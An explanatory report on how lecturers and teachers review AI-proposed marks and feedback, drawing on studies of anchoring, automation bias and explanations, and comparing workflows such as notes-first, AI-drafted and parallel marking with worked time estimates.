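*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) sorts false statements in AI feedback by what they conflict with, which also determines who can spot them. Feedback may contradict itself, for example by praising the structure in one paragraph and calling it confused in the next, and anyone who reads the whole comment can see that. It may contradict the facts of the subject, which an expert can notice without opening the essay. It may also contradict what the student wrote, which even an expert can catch only by checking the essay.

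How often this happens depends heavily on the task and the model. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% contained an error, although the model had the correct answers. If that rate held for the marker's 80 essays, five or six students would receive something false or misleading, and the screen would not show which ones. The rate for essays could be higher, because they have no answer key, or lower, because GPT-4 is now an old model.

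Some evidence suggests that AI feedback has improved. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants on 90 short answers from a programming course. Human raters scored the AI feedback higher on average, although one teaching assistant often wrote the best comment. Judging feedback on criteria such as naming a flaw, giving usable guidance and keeping a suitable tone, as these raters did, is different from checking every statement against a long essay. An AI model also rated the feedback and overrated its own, so a university can't safely leave the checking to the model that wrote the comments.

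False praise is more dangerous than false criticism. A student who cited her sources carefully will probably object if the feedback says they are missing, but she has no reason to complain if it calls her misreading of a source "perceptive". *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that students find it harder to detect feedback that calls a wrong answer correct. The marker may be the only person who could notice this kind of error.

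### Generic advice and comments that don't fit the mark

Feedback can be true and still of little use if it tells students what they left out but seldom what they got wrong. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed comments on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) suggested improvements in 75% to 92% of their comments, against 16% for the human teachers. But they pointed out a misunderstanding in only 5% to 7%, against 15% for the teachers. On the worst answers, the teachers' figure rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed at 5% to 7%. The researchers identified these features by searching for words such as "incorrect", which is a crude method, and the models were not the strongest available, but the gap on the worst answers is large.

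A marker can recognise generic advice by asking whether the comment would also fit the next essay. "Develop your critical analysis further" would fit nearly any essay. Replacing it with specific advice is harder, because the marker has to know where this student's analysis needs to go further.

A comment that obviously contradicts the mark, such as "Excellent" next to a 48, is the easiest error to see. But the models that Zhao and colleagues tested gave upbeat feedback on almost everything, and praised something in about half of the answers that teachers had graded between 0 and 2 out of 10. A marker who gets used to that tone may stop noticing when it doesn't fit. Separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology don't provide an independent check either, because they rose and fell almost together.

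The reviewer can also create a contradiction. If she raises a 62 to 72 and leaves the comments alone, the student gets a first with an explanation of why the work is a 2:1. *FeedEval* (2026) found that its automated evaluation most often rated AI feedback on essays as the most valid when the prompt included a human's score as well as the rubric. That is a reason to settle the mark before generating the comments, or at least to generate them again after changing it.

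### The counter-argument on page three

Suppose one of the 80 essays argues that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. On page three, the student spends a paragraph explaining that the charge would fall hardest on cleaners who travel at night, when no buses run, and proposes an exemption. The tool suggests a mark of 62 and comments: "Your case is clear and well organised, but you do not consider any counter-argument. Engaging with opposing views would strengthen your critical analysis."

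The comment is courteous and specific, refers to a real criterion in the rubric, and fits a mark of 62. It is also plausible, because many student essays do lack a counter-argument. The marker could read the feedback carefully three times and find no reason to doubt it.

A quick look at the essay might not help either. The student never wrote "counter-argument" or "critics claim", so a search for those words finds nothing, and the introduction and conclusion don't mention the cleaners. If the tool had praised a counter-argument on page three, the marker could have checked that page, but to confirm that an essay has *no* counter-argument, she has to read all of it. She must then recognise the paragraph about the cleaners as an objection to the student's own case and connect it with the tool's comment.

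Longer feedback contains more statements of this kind. OpRaise found that human feedback averaged 100 to 200 words and that AI feedback was three to eight times as long. When the researchers kept both to the same length, staff and students in focus groups struggled to tell them apart, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to how closely anyone has read the essay. The marker can read 300 words of feedback in little more than a minute, but she needs about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word essay.

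If she does find the paragraph, she has to delete the comment, judge the student's critical analysis against the rubric herself, decide whether the mark should change, and look for other advice that rests on the false claim. The 62 may have depended on the same mistake, and the tool's explanation can't show whether it did. If she releases the feedback unchanged, the student will read that she should have done something she had already done on page three.

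## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs

Even a conscientious lecturer could release the comment about the missing counter-argument. Seeing the proposed 62 moves her own judgement towards it, and she may look less hard for mistakes because a machine produced it. Changing the mark would also take extra work. And if the last 30 comments were fine, she has little reason to expect a problem with this one. These causes need different remedies. Hiding the proposed mark until she has read the essay should reduce its influence on her, but it wouldn't help an adviser whose manager treats every change as a delay.

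### Anchoring and automation bias

One reason reviewers accept wrong AI outputs is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a figure they have already seen. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. A proposed mark is a far better clue than a wheel, so a marker has some reason to move towards it. But she will also move towards a wrong mark, whether an AI or a colleague proposed it. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, those who formed their own view first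 were harder to mislead, as one would expect if anchoring was at work.

Automation bias depends on the source being a machine. Much of the early research came from aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users missed it more often than students who had no aid. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though other instruments contradicted it.

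The marker can make both kinds of error. If the feedback omits a student's misreading of a source, she may not look for one. If it wrongly says that the essay has no counter-argument, she may believe it. The second error is more likely when the mark seems right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. A marker who thinks 62 is about right therefore has much less motive to check the comments.

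### The cost of disagreeing

The extra work of changing a mark is a greater burden for a marker who is short of time. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. They also relied more on algorithms that did better than people on average. This is sensible as a general policy, but it does not help a student whose case is an exception.

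Concern about how others will judge her can also push a reviewer towards the AI's answer or away from it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models this with a worker who chooses an answer, sees the AI's answer and how confident the AI is, and then decides whether to switch. An evaluator scores her work and, in one condition, also sees how often she switched. If the evaluator regards switching as a sign of poor judgement, she has a reason to keep her own answer even when the AI is probably right. The admissions adviser has the opposite incentive, because her manager sees her overrides and the delays they cause, but nobody asks her to explain a rejection she confirmed.

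### Vigilance when most outputs are right

Reviewers get little practice in finding mistakes when a tool is usually right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in a 1993 study in which people ran a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

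Some of this is a reasonable response to how rarely checking finds an error. If 7% of the feedback the marker checks contained a false statement, as in the Munich statistics exam, she would find one faulty comment in about every 14 essays. At eight minutes per essay, that is nearly two hours of careful reading for each error, even if she never misses one. After an hour in which every comment was right, reading faster feels like a good use of her time.

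A reviewer learns nothing from an error she misses. As Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* puts it, "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." The essay argues that experts are better protected because they can usually recognise an implausible output. This helps them catch an absurd mark, but it helps much less with the plausible errors that bunching produces.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

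In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, June 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether the source of a wrong mark affects how well reviewers correct it. The experiment involved 1,339 practising schoolteachers in Greece. Each saw a student's five-part exercise in their own subject with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list showed which answers were correct.

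The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the generous version, where only one was correct. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the mark of 5, and told the rest that an algorithmic grading system had proposed it. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The main measure was the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

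gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

In the harsh version, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of |5 − 8| = 3, one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who gave 8 had a gap of 0. In the generous version, leaving the 5 unchanged also gave a gap of 3, and lowering it to 3 gave a gap of 1.

| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% interval) |
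|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the headline result, teachers were 22% further from the right answer for harsh marks under the AI label. This is the adjusted effect of 0.30 marks divided by the gap without that label, 1.38 marks. The adjustment accounts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and general leniency. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14%. Both differences are less than a third of a mark on a ten-point scale.

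The absolute gaps are more worrying than the effect of the label. Teachers who believed a colleague had set the harsh mark still missed the fair one by 1.38 on average, with the correct answers ticked in front of them. That average would result if 46% of them had left the mark at 5 and the rest had given the fair 8. Under the AI label, the equivalent share would be 53%, though many teachers may instead have moved the mark part of the way.

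Goulas and colleagues see strong anchoring in these marks, but the experiment can't show how strong, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark. Some of the gap could reflect other habits, such as giving credit for effort or avoiding very low marks. A habit of marking generously would move teachers up towards 8 in the harsh version but keep them above 2 in the generous one, which may be partly why the gaps were larger when the proposed marks were generous.

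In the generous version, the researchers found no clear difference between the labels. Teachers corrected those marks poorly under either label, missing the fair mark by almost two points. The interval for the difference is also wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis of all the teachers gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

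The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing a plan before they collected the data, but the public plan was simpler than the experiment itself. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the registry entry, describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. It doesn't mention harsh and generous versions, and its main outcome is how close teachers stay to the first marker's grade. The difference between harsh and generous errors therefore needs replication more than the general comparison of labels does.

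Reviewers may be more inclined to excuse harsh marking errors when a machine makes them than when a person does. If so, this would mainly affect the strongest students, because the AI models in the British essay studies marked the best essays too low.

### Strictness taken for competence

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each perception. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility (how accountable the grader seemed for its decisions) for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately and the perceptions overlap. For generous marks, all five perceptions worked in the other direction, and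 teachers who thought less of the AI corrected its mark more.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, summarises their interpretation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teresa Amabile's 1983 article *Brilliant but cruel* had already examined why harsh critics can seem more capable than kind ones.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers gave the ratings after the marks, so a teacher who had just left a 5 in place had a reason to think well of whoever proposed it, as the news site Silicon Canals pointed out. The article also explains the 73% by saying that the AI label went with *higher* perceived ability, which is difficult to reconcile with its own ratings. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though by less in the harsh one.

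It seems clear that general distrust of AI didn't stop these teachers from accepting its grading mistakes. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.03 on willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," Megalokonomou said in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026).

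Confidence with technology didn't seem to protect teachers either. For harsh marks, the label's effect was 0.49 among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, 0.46 among those under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree and 0.53 among humanities teachers. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those with lower technological confidence. Some of the intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first groups are worse reviewers, but it gives a university little reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best checkers.

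### What a label can and cannot test

The teachers didn't use an AI system in the study. They read a sentence about where a mark came from, then judged a single exercise in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes. No one's grade depended on their answers. This simple setup makes the effect of the label easier to interpret, because typing an 8 took no more effort than typing a 5 and no manager was watching. The teachers also hadn't just seen a series of correct AI marks, so a decline in vigilance can't explain the result.

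For the same reason, the experiment covers only part of what a lecturer marking 80 essays faces. She has no list of ticks, her tool provides fluent comments, and she has a deadline. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead reviewers to rely more on AI or more on their own judgement. Relying more on AI seems likelier for a tired marker who can release marks by pressing a button, but this experiment can't confirm that. It also can't provide a detection rate for university marking, since an essay rarely has a fair mark that can be worked out by counting.

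### When written reasons make a wrong answer more convincing

A natural remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University with real output from GPT-4. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. All participants were taught that effective praise credits something specific the student did and doesn't just say "good job".

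Participants judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI help. In the other four they saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with highlighted passages, written reasons, or both. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20. They also made sure its first five verdicts were right, so that participants would not lose confidence in it early.

| What participants saw | Tutors' errors when AI was wrong | Panel's errors when AI was wrong | Tutors' errors when AI was right | Panel's errors when AI was right |
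|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

The cases that the AI got wrong were also hard for the tutors, who failed on about half of them without help. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict made them fail more often. They rejected about a third of the wrong answers when they saw the verdict alone, and only a quarter when it came with written reasons.

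Written reasons made the tutors more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Over 20 cases, the reasons prevented an average of 0.8 mistakes where the AI was right but added almost 0.4 where it was wrong, so total mistakes fell only from about 5.9 with the verdict alone to 5.5. Neither written reasons nor highlighting significantly improved overall accuracy, and highlighting had no significant effect on how readily the tutors followed the AI.

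Whether written reasons help overall depends on how accurate the AI is. If the tutors had reacted the same way to a less accurate tool, written reasons would have made them perform worse overall once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since reviewers might become more suspicious of a poorer tool. But it shows why a university can't assume explanations will help its reviewers just because they helped on a task that AI does well.

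The tutors also took longer when they had an explanation to read, spending ten to twelve seconds on a case compared with about six for the verdict alone. The task was much shorter than marking an essay. Models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer mistakes on it, but there is no obvious reason their wrong explanations would be less persuasive.

Earlier research on explanations, as summarised by Chen and colleagues, had mixed results. Causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. But when an AI gave a correct answer for a faulty reason, most people tried to make sense of the reason and didn't question the answer. People were more likely to become suspicious when a written explanation and a visual one contradicted each other.

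An explanation is probably most useful when checking it takes less work than redoing the task. A comment such as "The student misquotes the source on page two" directs the marker to one sentence. A comment such as "You do not consider any counter-argument" may make a mark of 62 more convincing without making the mark easier to check.

No results have been reported yet from a larger grading trial. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan for about 1,500 teachers to mark short examples with no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with context and a one-sentence reason. Some suggestions would be wrong, so the researchers could see whether a reason helps teachers tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The Greek experiment had no group without a suggested grade, but this trial does. It was due to end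 in January 2026, but its registry entry dates from October 2025 and still lists it as "in development".

### Reviewers who distrust AI too much

Reviewers can also fail by overruling an AI that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance. A good reviewer avoids both by telling right outputs from wrong ones. A reviewer who is merely more suspicious will catch more errors but also overrule more correct marks.

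In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. Both tendencies can exist because people may trust a system at first and lose that trust when they see it fail.

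The Carnegie Mellon tutors showed some of this distrust. Across all conditions, they made mistakes on 19.5% of the cases that the AI got right, compared with 13.1% for the online panel. The panel followed the AI more often and was more accurate overall, at 74.7% against 71.2%. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. These results are weak evidence that expertise makes people worse reviewers, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the panel without AI. The tutors' extra scepticism helped when the AI was wrong, but it was wrong in only four of every 20 cases.

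*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes a similar problem among medical teachers who classified exam questions by the level of thinking they require. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to overconfidence. The classification has several levels, so the teacher and the AI could both be wrong about the same question. Even so, the result suggests that disagreeing with the AI doesn't prove a reviewer was careful.

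Studies in real courses are more encouraging but rely more on reviewers' own accounts of what they do. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), American schoolteachers valued the AI's comments but edited its feedback and questioned its scores. They were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in the tool than most of their colleagues. Their preference for the comments could also lead them to miss errors, because a false statement in a helpful-looking comment is harder to spot than an odd score.

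*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory economics course with 354 students. The course's 11 teaching assistants could accept or reject the AI's judgements, edit its suggestions or write their own feedback, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*. In interviews, the assistants said the AI's mistakes had little impact. Nothing took effect by default, and they had learned that the AI tended to be too strict. When its judgement differed from theirs, some used the passages it had highlighted to recheck their own.

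This kind of attention was missing in the Greek experiment. The design probably helped the assistants here, because they had to choose each suggestion. Knowing the AI's usual error also gave them something specific to look for. But they could describe only the mistakes they had noticed. An assistant who unknowingly accepted a false criticism would also say that errors had done little harm.

A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), could provide a stricter test on real student work. The researchers plan to have 3,000 teachers mark handwritten scripts without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant built by the researchers to be either fair or harsh. Because some teachers mark without AI, the researchers could measure how far a harsh assistant lowers marks. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, and its registry entry contains no results.

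## How the order of work changes a marker's oversight

In the Greek experiment and most of the Carnegie Mellon one, reviewers saw a proposed answer before they gave their own. A university can change that order without a better model, because it decides what markers do before they see the AI's output. British pilots and guidance describe five ways of arranging the work, which differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the marker and how much time they save.

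### AI first, then a human check

In the simplest arrangement, the lecturer with 80 essays sees the proposed mark and feedback before she reads any of the essay. She forms her own view last, if at all. With the essay on congestion charges, she first reads the comment that the student considers no counter-argument. She may then reach the paragraph about night cleaners on page three, but after that comment she could easily take it for an aside rather than a counter-argument.

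Staff in Jisc's pilot noticed the same danger. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that the ten universities trying Graide were among 38 UK colleges and universities using three tools built for education (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic). A second strand tried custom assistants based on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc set few rules but required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

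Reviewing AI feedback critically proved harder than Jisc expected. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, published in May 2026, Tom Moule describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences the educators who are supposed to be reviewing it, and minimal checking, in which an educator skims the work and the feedback and clicks "next". Workload helps explain the minimal checking, which at first looked like a lack of diligence. The institutions had joined the pilot to reduce workload, so staff expected to be able to trust the output to some extent. If they had to study both the essay and the feedback closely, they could fairly ask why they were using AI at all.

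Jisc collected these observations through community sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one conversations. *AI in Assessment and Feedback*, by TeacherMatic, one of the suppliers, states that the pilot "was not a controlled experiment". The pilot can therefore show which problems staff noticed, but not how often they missed a wrong mark.

Jisc scheduled the pilot for September 2025 to August 2026 and brought its evidence together in a report on 3 November. Student Voice AI's *Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells analysis of student comments, reports that the strongest uses were limited tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback, with the educator still making the judgement. If that summary is accurate, the pilot's evidence favours arrangements in which the marker judges the work before the AI writes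 anything.

### What careful checking does to the time saved

The AI-first arrangement is tempting because it saves time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without AI the lecturer takes 15 minutes to read and judge an essay and 10 to write the feedback. If the tool does both and she scans the result for 4 minutes, she saves 21 of those 25 minutes. Writing took only 10, so at least 11 of the minutes saved come from reading and judging less. Just reading a 2,000-word essay would take her about 8 minutes, twice as long as the scan.

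If she reads and judges the essay as before, then lets the tool draft the feedback and spends 3 minutes checking it, each essay takes 18 minutes, which saves 7. Over 80 essays, she would work for 24 hours, compared with 33 hours and 20 minutes without AI and 5 hours and 20 minutes if she only scanned. Scanning saves three times as much time, but nearly all of the extra saving comes from leaving out her own judgement of the essays.

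As long as the marker still reads and judges the work, the saving per essay is

saving = w − c

where w is the time she would have spent writing the feedback and c is the time she spends checking and correcting the draft. With w at 10 minutes, AI could save at most 40% of her time, and then only if she checked nothing. If one draft in five needed a further 10 minutes of rewriting, c would rise from 3 to 5 on average and the saving would fall to 5 minutes. Long drafts reduce it too. At the lengths OpRaise recorded, AI feedback could easily reach 800 words, which takes more than three minutes to read before she has checked any of it against the essay. A university that wants to save time should probably limit the length of the drafts.

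The table uses the same assumed figures for each arrangement. Reading and judging takes 15 minutes, except in the scan, and checking a draft takes 3 minutes.

| Arrangement | What the marker sees first | When she forms her view | Minutes per essay | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The essay | While reading | 25 | 0 |
| AI first, quick scan | Proposed mark and feedback | Hardly at all | 4 | 21 |
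| AI first, full review | Proposed mark and feedback | While reading, with the AI's mark in mind | 18 | 7 |
| Notes-first marking | The essay | Before she sees the AI's output | 18 | 7 |
| AI writes up her notes | The essay | Before the AI writes anything | 18 | 7 |
| Comments based on her earlier ones | The essay, later with suggested comments | Unaided at first, then alongside suggestions | 25, later 18 | 0, later 7 |
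| Parallel marking, own feedback | The essay | Before she sees the AI's mark | 25, plus time for disagreements | None |

A full review takes 18 minutes whether the marker reads the essay before or after the AI's output. Reading the essay first seems slow only in comparison with a scan, which isn't a review. It adds only the little time it takes to write down her view, which she might otherwise have kept in her head.

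Measured savings are harder to find. In a survey reported in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026), half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, a third said it had reduced their hours and one in ten said it had added work. Those answers cover every use of AI, including lesson planning, so they may be weak evidence about marking. FE News' *Digital Assessment* reports that AI-assisted marking is a priority for over 60% of the awarding organisations in a recent survey. The bodies behind that survey, including the awarding organisation NCFE, say future research still needs to examine where AI increases efficiency once the costs of human review and quality assurance are included.

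### Notes-first marking

Jisc prefers to resolve the conflict with what it calls dual marking. The educator reads the essay and makes notes before she sees the AI's feedback. She then compares the two and gives the tool her notes on the essay and on its draft feedback, which it uses to write a second draft. TeacherMatic has features that support this order, and staff can also build it into a custom assistant.

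With the congestion essay, her notes might include "p. 3, night cleaners, proposes exemption, good". If the draft claims that the student considers no counter-argument, she can see that it contradicts her notes and settle the matter in a minute by turning back to the page. She no longer needs to suspect the comment to catch the error. In the randomised experiment with trainee teachers, those who formed a view first were also harder to mislead. Jisc's posts on the pilot report only the experience of people who tried it, with no comparable measurement.

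However, Jisc's suggested division of labour weakens the method. To save time, Jisc wants the human to concentrate on the work's overall effectiveness and some of its standout aspects, while the AI analyses how far the work meets the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. But deciding how far an essay meets the criteria is most of marking. If the lecturer writes only "clear, well organised, solid 2:1", nothing in her notes contradicts the false comment about counter-arguments, and they may even make it seem more plausible. Adding a provisional mark and one line for each criterion would take another minute or two and give her something to compare with the draft.

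Once the tool has the marker's notes, its second draft will tend to agree with them, so she can't treat that agreement as a second opinion. Only the first draft, which the tool produced without her notes, could alert her to something she had missed.

A marker can also skip the first step. If the AI draft is one click away, at 11 p.m. on essay 60 she may well open it before the essay and write her notes afterwards. Software can prevent this by hiding the draft until she has saved a mark and notes. She should still be able to change the mark later, as long as she goes back to the essay for her reasons.

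### Letting the AI write up the marker's notes

An AI can draft feedback without reading the essay. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025), the London School of Economics' guidance for the 2025/26 academic year, includes a scenario in which a lecturer has more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks. She reads each one, writes an anonymous summary of which criteria it met and roughly how well, and gives the summary and the rubric to Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot drafts the feedback, which she then reviews and adapts. In other scenarios, a lecturer with a repetitive strain injury dictates comments while reading, and another photographs handwritten notes for an AI tool to transcribe and organise.

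The marker has formed her view before the AI produces anything, and there is no proposed mark to influence her. Checking is also easier than in the other arrangements. An AI that never received the essay can still invent details, but she can spot them by comparing its text with her notes, without reopening the essay. The 3 minutes in the table may therefore be more than she needs.

The main weakness is thin notes. If Copilot is told only that a student met the criterion for critical analysis at about 60%, its feedback can't explain why and would suit every student with the same figures. LSE expects the lecturer to personalise the draft, but the more she corrects, the less time she saves. It would be better to include specific details, such as the cleaners on page three, in the notes from the start.

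This arrangement also means the AI can't catch anything she missed. If she skims past the paragraph about the cleaners, Copilot will turn her mistake into fluent prose. In another LSE scenario, the AI does provide a little of this help. A teaching assistant uses an AI tool to compare his comments with the grade and the rubric, because students had complained about glowing comments beside low grades. The tool checks a judgement he has already made, and the worst it can do is raise a false alarm.

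*Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reports interviews with students and markers at King's Business School in London about a feedback system with shared rubrics, aligned comments and editable templates. Students found the feedback detailed and personal. Markers attributed the personal feel to careful standardisation combined with room for their own discretion. They also valued having less administrative work and greater consistency across the marking team. These opinions don't show whether the comments were accurate, but they suggest that students can experience feedback as personal even when their marker didn't write each sentence from scratch.

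### Comments drawn from the marker's earlier ones

Unlike the lecturer's tool, Graide uses no large language model, according to Jisc. It looks for patterns that connect features of students' work with the comments an educator has already made, and recommends a similar comment when new work resembles earlier work. Jisc compares this to a master checking that an apprentice is following instructions.

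On the first essays, the tool has few of the marker's judgements to draw on, so she reads, judges and writes much as she always has. Later, it suggests feedback based on her own earlier judgements. This gives her more control over the content than she has over a chatbot's feedback, but it also makes a wrong suggestion harder to notice, because it sounds like something she would say. Jisc describes her task as verifying that the feedback reflects her previous judgements, but feedback can do that and still be wrong for the essay she is marking.

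Suppose six of the first 20 essays she marked had no counter-argument, and she said so each time. Like those six, the congestion essay never uses a phrase such as "critics claim", so the tool recommends the same comment. The comment is consistent with her earlier marking but wrong here, because this student did include a counter-argument. The tool may also repeat her own mistakes, such as applying a misjudgement from essay 3 to essay 40. Ofqual's working paper of January 2026 (Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*) lists bias learned from human marking as a potential problem for systems trained on marked work.

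The time saved depends on how much students' answers have in common. It is probably largest for short answers and calculations, where many students make the same few errors. If the lecturer's first 20 essays took 25 minutes each and the other 60 took 18, she would save 7 hours, somewhat less than with notes-first marking. If every essay argued something different, she might save almost nothing.

### Parallel marking and disagreements

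In parallel marking, the lecturer and the AI mark the same essay without seeing each other's result. Someone then compares the marks, and a rule determines what happens when they differ. For example, in a Queen Mary University of London pilot of a tool called EduMark AI, educators and the AI assessed the same anonymised work at the same time, which the university called "shadow marking".

The shadow exercise is a good way to test a tool's marks, because the AI cannot influence the human marks they are compared with, but it doesn't test how well people review the tool's output. EduMark AI also has an "Educator Review" stage, in which an educator can approve, amend or add to the AI's feedback before students receive it. Even excellent agreement in the shadow exercise wouldn't show that an educator would catch a false comment at that stage, because she sees the AI's feedback first.

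A university could also use parallel marking routinely to check its human markers. According to the University of Cambridge (2026), the OpRaise researchers suggest that large discrepancies between AI and human marks could flag work for another person to review, and they insist that a human should always determine the final mark.

The bunching they found makes such a rule hard to set. Suppose a university sends every essay with a gap of more than 10 marks to a second reader. The AI was almost 12 marks out on average for firsts and for essays below 50, so the rule would flag many of these essays even when the lecturer had marked them correctly. It would also miss some of her errors. If she gave 63 to an essay that deserved 75, the AI would probably give it a mark in the 60s too, and their agreement would seem to confirm her mark. The rule should work much better for slips, such as typing 46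 instead of 64. Before choosing a threshold, the university could run the tool on essays it has already marked and see which gaps are unusual at each level.

Someone must then resolve the disagreement. If the lecturer resolves it herself with the AI's mark in front of her, she faces the same pull towards that mark as in the AI-first arrangement, though she has her own mark to defend. A colleague who reads the essay before seeing either mark gives a more independent judgement. Averaging the two marks would be quick but wrong. If the lecturer gives 75 and the AI, which bunches its marks, gives 63, the average is 69, and the student misses a first although no human reader thought the work was a 2:1.

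Parallel marking rarely saves the first marker any time. In the invented figures, she still spends 25 minutes on each essay, and if a colleague spends 15 minutes on one flagged essay in five, the average rises to 28. Parallel marking saves time only if it replaces a slower process. A department where a second marker spends 15 minutes on every essay uses 40 minutes per essay, so switching would save 12. LSE's guidance rules this out, because it bars AI from replacing second markers or moderators "in any capacity".

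Jisc lists parallel marking among the methods that helped build human oversight into the pilot. However, its posts describe only notes-first marking in detail, so Jisc may be using the two names for much the same thing.

### Ofqual's models and the difference between checking and marking

Williamson examines a wider set of arrangements, including some that would break Ofqual's current rules. If an AI were the primary marker, human experts could second-mark every response, second-mark only some, or just monitor the statistical properties of the AI's marks. If people did the marking, an AI could check the quality of their marking or pick out unusual answers that need attention.

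Each of the AI-first models would catch different errors. Statistical monitoring could reveal marks bunched too closely together, but it couldn't find the one student whose counter-argument the AI overlooked. Second-marking a sample would find some individual errors but leave the other scripts unread. Second-marking everything could find the most, but Williamson warns that it is difficult to add human review without cancelling the efficiency gains. A second marker who reads and judges every essay spends the same 15 minutes on each that the first marker would have spent, so the AI saves only the time spent writing feedback.

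A lecturer who reviews an essay is marking it a second time only if she doesn't know the first mark. In Williamson's description of marking in high-stakes qualifications, trained experts apply assessment criteria as they match, scan, scrutinise and evaluate what a candidate has written. A marker doing this asks what mark the essay deserves. Someone who checks a proposed 62 is more likely to ask whether 62 is defensible, which is a much easier test to pass. Experienced markers often differ by five marks or more, so a lecturer who would have given 67 can honestly find nothing wrong with 62, and the student gets five marks fewer than if she had marked the essay herself.

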